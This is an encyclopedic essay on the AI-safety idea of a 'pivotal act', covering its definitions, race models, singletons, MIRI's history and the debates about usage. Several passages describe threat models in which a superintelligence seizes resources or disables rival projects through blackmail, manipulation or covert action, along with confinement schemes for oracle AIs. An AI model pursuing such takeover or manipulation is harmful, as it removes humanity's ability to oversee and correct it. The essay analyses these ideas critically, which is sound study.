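# The pivotal act: an idea in AI safety and effective altruism, and its critics

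## The problem the idea was meant to solve

A pivotal act, as most people now use the term, is a single action that stops anyone else from building an artificial intelligence (AI) that destroys the world. The people carrying it out would usually use a powerful AI under their direction. The standard example is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI builds microscopic machines that find and destroy the graphics chips (GPUs) every rival would need to train its system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer most responsible for the idea, gives this example in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) to convey how much power such an act would take, and adds that he does not advocate it.

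The idea answers a particular worry about how AI development could end, and the worry needs some vocabulary.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which AGI must match the most competent humans. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The paper suggests it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. Many people in this debate expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because an AGI could do AI research itself and each better system would speed up work on the next. They call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. Doubters point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change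 anything.

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its designers, or humanity, intend. In *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, divides this work into two parts. The first is choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system pursues it to the limit. The second is instilling that goal through training. Engineers can't do this directly, so they reward good behaviour and hope that the AI acquires the right goal. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them a craving for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food.

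An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. MIRI expects one by default if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. It reasons that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would tend to take the resources and get rid of the people who might interfere. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within twenty years reasonable, and on another occasion said more than 50%. Yann LeCun, who founded Facebook's AI laboratory, rejects MIRI's reasoning and argues that such machines would have no intrinsic desire for self-preservation.

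### Why one careful project is not enough

If MIRI is roughly right about the danger, one laboratory cannot prevent a catastrophe just by making its own AGI safe. Even if it takes the extra years needed to build an AGI that does what its makers intend, other laboratories will still be working on theirs. If one of them finishes a year later with less care, the catastrophe will still happen, only later.

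Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the ability to build a dangerous system is spreading because graphics chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading group becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by increasingly weak groups with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power. If all the large developers agreed to hold back, they would delay the deadline for solving the problem but not remove it, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

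The same point rules out the easy answer of building only AI too weak to hurt anyone. *AGI Ruin* grants that this would be safe, but compares it to building a sponge, which is harmless and does nothing to stop Facebook's laboratory from finishing a dangerous system six months later. MIRI also observes that cautious projects may halt voluntarily, but incautious ones will continue regardless.

On this view, the world is only as safe as the least careful group with enough chips to build a powerful AI. The leading developer has a lot of control over its own AI but, by ordinary means, little over anyone else's.

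### The race between projects

The problem gets worse if the projects are competing, because being careful takes time. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a small mathematical model to work out how much safety rival teams would give up to finish first.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* = 1.

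Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut makes those wins riskier by *ε*. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). At that level, no team can do better by changing only its own choice, and the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

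The table shows the formulas' results for *μ* = 1. At this value, the largest possible gap in capability between two teams equals the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Chance of disaster if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
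| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more hostility between them both raise the danger here. More information about rivals also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who can see a rival close behind cuts corners to stay in front. Extra teams can lower the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners.

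These percentages come from assumptions, and nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real laboratories. Some evidence suggests that people in a race behave in roughly this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment was a game in which participants stood in for companies and governments.

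Governments have also begun to talk about AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI, but they judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### What winning might mean

In the 2013 model, the race ends when the first team finishes. Yudkowsky worries about what happens next, when one safe AGI exists and several unsafe ones are on the way. Whether finishing first solves this problem depends on how large a lead it gives the team.

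The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized much of this vocabulary, uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. Historical examples are debatable. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on the relevant chapter, one participant proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each carried out by a few hundred men. Others replied that the conquests also depended heavily on smallpox and large numbers of local allies. The same participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, which drew the objection that the Soviet Union had survived losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the Germans a few years earlier.

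The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a very fast jump in capability, particularly one that took the world by surprise, could give its owner such an advantage, but that without a jump there was little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Rendall and colleagues also cite doubts of a more military kind. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

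If somebody gained a decisive advantage and used it, the result could be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a friendly superintelligent machine that stays mostly out of sight, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces.

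Bostrom says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. All of them can solve problems of global coordination, and he lists dangerous arms races first among these. The main risk is that everything depends on one singleton. If it is bad, it faces neither the emigration nor the competition from neighbours that may weaken a badly run state, and good surveillance might make it permanent. Bostrom also mentions that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to prevent anyone else from catching up, which is the step that matters most for pivotal acts.

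### Who the people are

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's history, its original purpose was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI later came to see alignment as the central problem, and says it was the first organisation to work on it as a technical problem. It now believes that its efforts failed and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves alignment.

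A community whose members call themselves rationalists grew around Yudkowsky's writing. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) traces it to the blog *Overcoming Bias* in about 2006. Its best-known meeting place is the web forum LessWrong, where much of the argument over pivotal acts took place. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a critical primer on the movement, describes its founding project as an attempt to "debug" human thinking by using explicit reasoning about probabilities to correct the biases psychologists have documented. The danger from AI was an early preoccupation of the community, but a person can be interested in clear thinking without sharing that preoccupation.

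Effective altruism is a separate movement with a broader aim. The Centre for Effective Altruism defines it, without mentioning AI, as a philosophy of combining compassion with evidence and reason "to find the most effective ways to help others." Shultz (2026) quotes this definition in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* before criticising the movement. Supporters have also given to global health and animal welfare, and those who came to rank AI among the largest threats did so by asking which problems were biggest and most neglected.

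Funding connects AI safety and effective altruism. The Effective Altruism Forum records in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* that by July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, remains a major funder of AI safety work. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant.

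Another group is the companies that build the systems, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic has the closest personal ties to this world. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, got to know each other on a car journey, discussing which charitable causes do the most good. Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Staff also move between the institutions. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes leaving the grantmaker after almost seven years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

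These people read each other's work and often fear the same outcome, but they disagree sharply about what to do. MIRI wants the AI companies to stop, and considers most of the industry's alignment work so far minimal. Carlsmith chose to work at one of the companies. Most of the companies' staff and investors joined or invested for other reasons.

People can accept the problem without accepting a pivotal act as the remedy. Many effective altruists never held the idea. Some work on malaria or factory farming and have no view of it, while others work on AI and think it mistaken. Objections came early from inside the community. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that humanity might need to leave a dangerous path, but proposed that many people and institutions bring about the change, without centring it on a single act. On LessWrong, a commenter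 responding to *Pivotal acts means something specific* suspected that thinking about AI risk would improve if people dropped the term, because it pushes them towards heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

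## What "pivotal act" means

Part of the disagreement about pivotal acts comes from people using the phrase for different things. Yudkowsky's definition, in the *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, a now defunct website conceived as a successor to Wikipedia, covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition does not mention AI, rival laboratories or force. The entry also compares the situation to a board game, in which a pivotal act upsets the current board by securing a win or making one drastically more likely. Winning here means that humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence with its long-term future intact.

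In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, the LessWrong user Raemon dates the entry to 2015. Raemon only started hearing people discuss the term in 2020, and saw it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations about alignment in 2021. Raemon's impression is that most people picked it up from context and never read the entry. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the Arbital project ended in 2017, and LessWrong's staff later worked with MIRI to move its public pages to LessWrong.

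### The change in November 2021

The definition used to be broader. *By Editor*, an old index of Arbital, lists the entry as "Pivotal event", with a one-line summary about AIs that can drastically change the rest of the game. An event counted if it settled a win or a loss, or drastically changed the odds of either. The first example was an AI without human values taking over the universe.

On 16 November 2021 a LessWrong contributor, with Yudkowsky's agreement, narrowed the entry to good events, having noticed that people in conversation usually meant ways of saving the world. Under the wide definition, the answer to a question like "what's the easiest pivotal act?" was misleading, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. The revised entry uses "existential catastrophe" for the bad events and "astronomically significant event" for good and bad events together. In older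 discussions, a warning that some AI could cause a pivotal event may therefore mean that it could kill everyone.

### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he defined it narrowly because he expected people to stretch it. *Guarded definition*, another Arbital entry, explains the practice with a story. Alice studies how people choose food in supermarkets. She argues that people are part of nature, so their choices are a kind of natural selection, and an evolutionary biology programme should fund her paper. Bob and his fellow researchers respond by adopting the phrase "ecologically natural selection" for things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then claims that the new phrase covers supermarkets too, she takes away the words they had set aside for their own subject, which Yudkowsky regards as unusually discourteous.

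In the case of "pivotal act", he was thinking of grant applications. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers money for "AI safety". Making something smarter than its makers safe is very hard, and a researcher who tries may have nothing to show for it. It is much easier to finish a paper on self-driving vehicles putting lorry drivers out of work, or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. An applicant can still connect the paper on lorry drivers to the funder's fear by arguing that unemployment could slow economic growth, slower growth could make countries more hostile to each other, and hostile countries would find it harder to prevent an AI arms race.

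Every step of that argument could be true, but Yudkowsky objects that the paper is only one small input among the many that affect the world's economic growth. He calls this a bait and switch, because the danger of extinction makes the field look important and the money then goes to work with little bearing on extinction. Funders could avoid the problem by calculating how much each project improves humanity's odds. Yudkowsky doubts that anybody can put solid numbers on this, so he asks funders to look instead for effects that change the situation directly.

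He grants that the hard problem may be too hard. Even then, he argues, the lorry-driver paper is a good choice only if nobody can find a neglected and workable project that would do more.

### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky uses a deck of cards to show what counts as pivotal. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for catastrophic ones, and the other cards are lesser developments. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace comes up or some other card ends the game.

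General AI could still be built after voice assistants, which are much less powerful and may well come first. Some people argue that it won't be, because consumers want voice assistants and companies will build those instead.

If the cards in the entry's game are in random order and only an ace ends it, the chance of a good ending equals the fraction of aces that are red, no matter how many low cards come first.

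- A card that raises the red share from 10% to 90% is pivotal. Catastrophe was nine times as likely as success, and now the reverse is true. The game continues, and a black ace can still end it.
- A card that raises the share from 50% to 51% is not pivotal. Yudkowsky calls it highly desirable, but it leaves the nature of the game as it was.
- A card that makes the dealer 1% slower is not pivotal either. It postpones the ending without changing the odds.

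"Pivotal" is therefore much narrower than "worth doing". With about eight billion people alive, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, not counting future generations. Very few projects in history could compare with that, but it still would not meet the definition of a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky doesn't say how many points, between one and eighty, make a card pivotal. Eighty one-point cards would together do as much as the pivotal card. One of the main disagreements between him and his critics is whether small improvements add up like this.

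The conclusion about dealing more slowly rests on the simplifying assumption that nobody can change the colour of an ace during the game. In reality, researchers would spend any extra time on alignment. If superintelligence were ten years away, a 1% slowdown would give them about five more weeks, which would hardly matter. A delay of ten or twenty years might matter a great deal, and people have argued about whether to call it pivotal.

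### The entry's own cases

The most detailed positive example on Arbital involves uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it as a computer program. In the example, an AI that can build microscopic machines, but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail, uploads fifty researchers. They run at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years of working time per day.

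The upload doesn't save the world by itself, because the researchers might still fail to solve alignment. Yudkowsky counts it as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on. Without it, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work. The uploads also pass the test that the lorry-driver paper fails, because they would be the only uploads in existence, while the paper would be one influence among thousands.

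The entry lists human intelligence enhancement as potentially pivotal if the best enhanced people become significantly and qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today. A gene therapy that brought everybody up to an IQ of at least 120 is a borderline case. A very expensive method that adds the equivalent of five IQ points, and works unreliably on people who are already very smart, does not count. Yudkowsky seems to care most about how smart the smartest people become, presumably because he expects the hardest alignment work to need abilities that nobody has yet.

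A world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies is also a borderline case. Yudkowsky doesn't say why, but such a government could hold back every dangerous project for a long time and still leave alignment unsolved. Its value would depend on how well the monitoring worked, how long it lasted, and what people did in the meantime.

Yudkowsky lists curing cancer as not pivotal, commenting that it would be good but would not make progress on the alignment problem. The next item is proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Knowing that the hypothesis is true gives nobody a way to align a superintelligence or to stop a careless one. A proof found by an AI would also be evidence of how capable AI has become, and people may reasonably change their plans because of that, but Yudkowsky classifies the proof only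 by the effects of having the theorem.

#### The theorem-proving oracle

Yudkowsky wanted the concept partly for designing limited AIs. It is trivial to build a perfectly safe AI that can't do anything pivotal. Google Maps is one example, and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is another. The difficult part is finding a pivotal act that an AI could perform without being able to do certain other things, where that limit would make the AI much safer to build.

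Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents one failed attempt as a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps thinking of ways it could still do harm, such as manipulating the people who read its answers, and Alice keeps adding restrictions. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon, inside three layers of simulation. Eventually the AI can only produce proofs of theorems that people chose in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of modern mathematics. A verifier checks each proof and outputs a 0 or a 1, and nobody reads the proof.

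Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world, and she replies that it could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and seldom get stuck on proving one. With such a machine from the start, they would be perhaps a week or a month ahead. If Alice also lets the AI suggest theorems, it gains a way to influence the design of future AIs, and most of the safety is lost.

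Bob goes too far in calling the oracle "useless." *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a LessWrong post, tries to refute the claim that mathematical provers would not help at all. Its author thinks only two or three of the listed uses are practical for systems that people will build before AI progress becomes explosive. A few practical uses make the oracle helpful, but it would be pivotal only if one of them drastically improved humanity's chances. Yudkowsky says that MIRI would treat the oracle as a high priority if someone found such a use.

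### Three senses in use

Outside Arbital, the phrase has acquired other meanings. It helps to give each of them a name.

The *effects sense* is Yudkowsky's: any act with astronomically good effects, whatever the method.

The *shutdown sense* covers an act that stops all rival AI projects. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch describes acquaintances who argue that the best or only way to reduce the risk is for one team with a safe AGI to shut down all the others "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". *What are "pivotal acts"?*, on the volunteer-supported website AISafety.info, describes typical usage in a similar way, as a unilateral action, taken with powerful AI, that greatly delays AI progress or limits who can build dangerous systems. It also reports that Yudkowsky meant the term only for acts that use powerful AI. Arbital's list is less strict because it includes enhancing human intelligence,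 with no stated requirement that an AI do it.

The *takeover sense* covers any forcible seizure of control. The *Pivotal act* page on Issa Rice's personal wiki gives a version of this sense, in which a pivotal act might be something that lets a single entity take over the world, form a singleton, or keep others from doing so, with question marks after most of these guesses.

The senses overlap, but each includes events that the others leave out.

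| Event | Effects sense | Shutdown sense | Takeover sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty trustworthy researchers, uploaded and running at 10,000 times normal speed | Yes | No | No |
| Every government willingly joins a ban on dangerous AI, and it holds while researchers solve alignment | Yes | Yes | No |
| A laboratory uses its AI to disable all its rivals by force | Depends on what follows | Yes | Yes |
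| A hostile AI kills everyone and takes over the universe | No | Yes | Yes |
| A general seizes power in one country and ignores AI | No | No | Yes |

Arguments go wrong when they start in one column and finish in another.

Suppose someone argues that AI will destroy the world unless something drastically improves our prospects, so we need a pivotal act, and so some laboratory must shut down the rest. In the effects sense, the need for a pivotal act follows almost automatically, since it only repeats that something must drastically improve our prospects. The conclusion about laboratories uses the shutdown sense, and nothing in the argument supports it. To justify it, the speaker would have to explain why enhanced humans, fast uploads or an agreement between governments couldn't improve our prospects enough.

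Pivotal acts are good by definition, but an act that stops every rival is not necessarily good. Yudkowsky's card game includes a joker that permanently prevents any more aces from coming up. He calls it astronomically significant but not necessarily good. A tyranny that banned AI forever might be an event of this kind. It would remove the danger from superintelligence, but perhaps also most of the future's value.

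Using "pivotal act" to mean a takeover can lead both critics and defenders into bad arguments. A critic might dismiss research on human intelligence enhancement because its supporters call it pivotal and the critic assumes pivotal acts are coups. The objection to coups may be sound, but it doesn't apply to that research. A defender might respond to worries about an AI that forcibly disables laboratories by pointing out that a sufficiently persuasive article would also be a pivotal act. That is true in the effects sense, but it doesn't make the forcible plan safer or more legitimate.

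### Arguments over usage

By 2022, people had begun to call anything that delayed AGI by a few years or decades a "pivotal act". Raemon objected in *Pivotal acts means something specific* that the term doesn't mean that.

LessWrong commenters had already discussed in November 2021 whether bombing every semiconductor factory on Earth would be a pivotal act. One said it would not, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would have made the old chips sufficient. Another replied that if AI were going to kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers five to twenty times as long to solve alignment, which would certainly matter.

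A reply to Raemon's post partly settles the question. Delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for turning the extra time into a good outcome. For example, if a plan would succeed provided humanity survived for six years after AGI, then six years is enough. Raemon agreed, and added that the people in question had no such plan and seemed surprised that they needed one.

Other readers objected to any attempt to protect the term's definition. One gave up on the Arbital entry after a few paragraphs, annoyed that it had already introduced two synonyms, two related terms and two abandoned ones. The same reader suspected that the "AI alignment researchers" in the entry were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office, and denied that an author can make a usage rude by declaring it so. Raemon replied that Yudkowsky had been writing background material on an unfinished site, and that it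 was strange to discuss his concept while refusing to find out what he meant by it. Someone else proposed choosing duller names in future, such as "gigayear benefit", so that nobody would be tempted to borrow them.

In 2023, Johannes C. Mayer challenged the takeover sense in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*. Mayer was tired of hearing that a pivotal act meant letting a powerful AI loose on the world. Mayer defines it as whatever takes humanity out of danger and into a position from which it can flourish. A global institution that regulated AI effectively would count, and so would eating ten bananas in a minute if that somehow had that effect. This is compatible with Arbital's classification of world government as a borderline case, because Mayer assumes that the regulation works.

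Mayer concedes that the association with power has a real basis, because making sure that nobody ever builds a misaligned AGI requires a great deal of control over the world, as does effective regulation. But that control need not belong to one ruler. Mayer imagines an article so clear and so widely read that every AI researcher understands alignment too well to build a dangerous system by accident. Control would then be spread among the readers. The hypothetical is extreme, and it doesn't deal with anyone who would build a dangerous system on purpose. Mayer admits to having assumed, before writing the piece, that every pivotal act must directly put someone in a position of power.

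One commenter disliked the word "act" because it implies, without justification, that a single action has to remove the danger. People and AIs might instead lower the risk through many steps over months or years. Mayer answered that any sequence of actions, such as X, Y and Z, can be given one name, *ω*, and counted as a single act. This is logically valid, but it makes the word "act" almost meaningless. It also conflicts with Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which uses "pivotal act" for a single, large, world-changing act. Mayer's definition would include a successful thirty-year campaign by a hundred governments, which Critch would count as an alternative to a pivotal act.

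Mayer requires a pivotal act to save humanity with very high probability, while Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in the odds, so the fifty uploaded researchers qualify even though they may fail. Another commenter suggested that a misaligned AI might try to take over, narrowly fail after killing thousands or millions of people, and so frighten the major powers into banning AI development. The commenter was not recommending this. Mayer denied that releasing such an AI would be a pivotal act, because governments might just as easily hurry to build their own, and put the chance of a ban at probably less than 10%.

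In October 2024, LessWrong users disagreed about the shutdown sense in response to a post now indexed under the site's *Pivotal Acts*. Its original title warned that a "pivotal act AI" might not buy much time. The writer imagined an AI that shuts down every competing project, and argued that its owners could still face pressure from within their own project to launch a more powerful successor quickly. One reader objected that anything that fails to buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Another disagreed, citing the fifty uploads, which count because they improve the odds, even though they don't guarantee enough time.

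The writer accepted this defence but still changed the title, because the old one implied that the shutdown would be a good thing, and the writer had meant to leave that open. Removing the competition also makes it more likely that someone will successfully give a superintelligence a badly chosen goal, and the writer thought some such goals could lead to outcomes worse than extinction.

The writer then described a better case to show that a clearly pivotal act can leave very little time. The United Nations Security Council authorises an AI that stops all unauthorised projects and averts almost certain extinction. Voters worldwide must quickly choose the goal for its successor. All but one of the candidate goals would turn out well, and the other has an unnoticed flaw that would cause humanity to dwindle and die out over a few dozen generations. Launching the first AI was pivotal in the effects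 sense, because it drastically improved humanity's chances, but the voters still have to find the flaw before the deadline. Another commenter concluded more generally that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

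## The proposals, from a guardian AI to "burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky first hoped to build an AI that would take lasting charge of the world, after which nobody could build a dangerous rival. His earliest proposals therefore had no separate step for stopping other projects. *Timeline of AI safety* gives his institute's mission from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Over the next two decades, he and MIRI asked less and less of the first powerful AI. By 2022, they wanted it to do one job without killing everybody.

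### A guardian for the Solar System

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly" for an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, however intelligent it becomes. He called the first such AI to exceed human ability the Transition Guide. It would have to decide how much power to take, and he thought it should take as much as it could get, as quickly as possible. People fear power because humans tend to abuse it. He attributed that tendency to evolution and saw no reason why a designed mind would share it. He said that his conclusion depended on this premise.

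Yudkowsky's best guess at what the Guide would do was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator who runs a shared computer. The AI would develop nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and become a kind of operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. It would then let everyone choose between staying on Earth and uploading their mind, which would come with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People could do almost anything with their share, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at somebody's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

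Yudkowsky wanted a single guardian because he distrusted a world of many independent AIs, each running its own society. He argued that if weapons beat defences in such a world, an aggressive AI would eventually appear and conquer the others. He compared this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears, an early version of the card-game analogy on Arbital. If defences beat weapons, a cruel ruler could torture trillions of captives and nobody could break in to help them. A good guardian would solve both problems, but Bostrom's main worry about singletons applies to it in full.

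The programmers would not choose this outcome themselves. Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to support many separate civilisations if it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with power. He wanted the AI to check with its programmers while it was still growing. If it normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day, for example, it would stop and call them after making 50,000 without a review. This would only be a pause, because he thought a permanent limit would probably be impossible to justify to a Friendly AI.

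He had little hope of buying time through politics. The book's policy chapter marks regulation and giving up the technology with minus signs, and support for selected projects with a plus. MIRI nearly reversed this position when it later supported a treaty to halt development.

### What humanity would want

The 2001 plan left much to the AI's own philosophical judgement. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave the AI a more definite target, which was to act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wish they were.

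He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. The AI would make the same kind of inference for everyone alive, on much harder questions, and look for strong agreement among the results. It would give less weight to wishes that were unpredictable, self-contradictory or very hard to explain to the person who supposedly held them. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Preventing something would take less agreement than steering the world towards one specific future.

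Yudkowsky proposed this partly because he didn't want programmers to lock in their own moral code forever. People once considered slavery normal and might be making equally bad mistakes now. He also didn't want to give anyone a motive to fight over the AI. In one thought experiment, al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew in their position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that could lead even a badly mistaken person out of his errors. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to consult what all of humanity would want on reflection, and that they should then do the same. This argument might persuade builders who fear they are wrong, but Yudkowsky recognised that it gives no protection against a builder who wants to own the world.

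The procedure was meant as a starting point. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured some other arrangement, the AI would rewrite itself or shut down. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. He was unsure about this safeguard because a judge from our time might veto a good future, just as most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by things about the year 2000 that we regard as progress.

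Two large problems remained. The project had to finish before anyone else threw together a self-improving system with no safe goal. It also had to design a system that could hold any goal without automatically wiping out humanity, which Yudkowsky thought was harder than choosing the goal.

### How many people have to cooperate

In 2008 Yudkowsky turned to the question of who would have to help for a plan to succeed. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), sorts strategies as follows:

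- Unanimous strategies fail if even one person or small group refuses to cooperate. He considers them unworkable.
- Majority strategies need most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations. They sometimes work, but take decades.
- Local strategies need enough talent, will and money in one place to complete a specific task. Raising $100 million is hard, but he thinks it vastly easier than changing world politics.

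Eliezer Yudkowsky favoured building a Friendly AI first because a single group can speed up a desirable technology, whereas slowing down a dangerous one needs a majority and halting it tends to need everyone.

Whether a majority of Friendly AIs would be enough depends on what the first powerful AI can do. If it can't cause a catastrophe by itself, and a Friendly majority can protect people from a few hostile AIs, then a few failures would be survivable. Researchers could learn from each other's successes, and the law could penalise careless researchers. But suppose the first AI to cross some threshold could wipe out humanity if it were hostile, or prevent any hostile AI from arising if it were Friendly. The outcome would then depend on that one AI, which Yudkowsky calls a first-mover effect.

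He expected a sharp jump in intelligence partly because of how self-improvement might add up. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* = 0.9994, one improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and then the process dies out. If *k* = 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. A tiny difference in *k* can thus separate an AI that stalls from one that keeps improving, but it doesn't determine how fast the improvement would be. At 1.0006, the number of improvements per round takes more than 1,100 rounds to double, which could mean seconds or centuries depending on the length of a round.

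In one of the chapter's examples of a first-mover effect, an AI works out how proteins fold only three days before its rival and reaches nanotechnology only six hours before it, which lets it disable the rival's research. In another, the first AI absorbs the computing power of the internet and halts or slows all other AI projects through economic domination, covert action, blackmail or manipulation. This is a pivotal act in the shutdown sense, though the chapter doesn't call it that. The AI itself decides to act, so the people involved have already made their choice by then.

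Yudkowsky said his belief in sharp jumps was an opinion that he couldn't support with a precise calculation. He still thought it was safer to prepare for them, since an AI that stays Friendly through a sudden jump should also stay Friendly through slow growth, just as a bridge built for trucks will hold a car. If no jump came, people should be able to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. The bridge comparison works less well for strategy than for the AI's design. By his own account, a majority strategy takes decades of political work, so a group that had spent those decades preparing to act alone would be starting late.

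The chapter also contains an early form of the argument Yudkowsky later made with the sponge: AIs that voluntarily stop growing at some fixed level "cancel out of the equation" unless they can defeat unlimited AIs or prevent people from building them. Any limited AI he later proposed had to meet this condition.

### One job instead of the whole future

By the time Yudkowsky wrote about pivotal acts on Arbital, he was considering a much more modest first AI. This task AI would do one limited job under its operators' direction and leave the long-term future to people, or to AIs they built later with more care.

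This looks easier because an AI with one job only needs to know what the finished job looks like and what damage to avoid along the way. An AI that runs the future has to be right about almost everything people value, and its makers may never be able to correct their misunderstandings. The makers of a single-task AI can also withhold abilities it doesn't need. The AI in the uploading example may not model human minds in any detail, which would make it harder for it to manipulate anyone.

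Arbital warns that the savings may be smaller than they look, because most interesting jobs need general cognitive abilities and even a bounded goal can raise very complicated questions about what people value. For example, one job on the entry's list is to prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences. Yudkowsky adds that in the nice case the AI would do this only temporarily and with "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". Somebody has to decide how much damage is acceptable, and the AI has to understand that decision.

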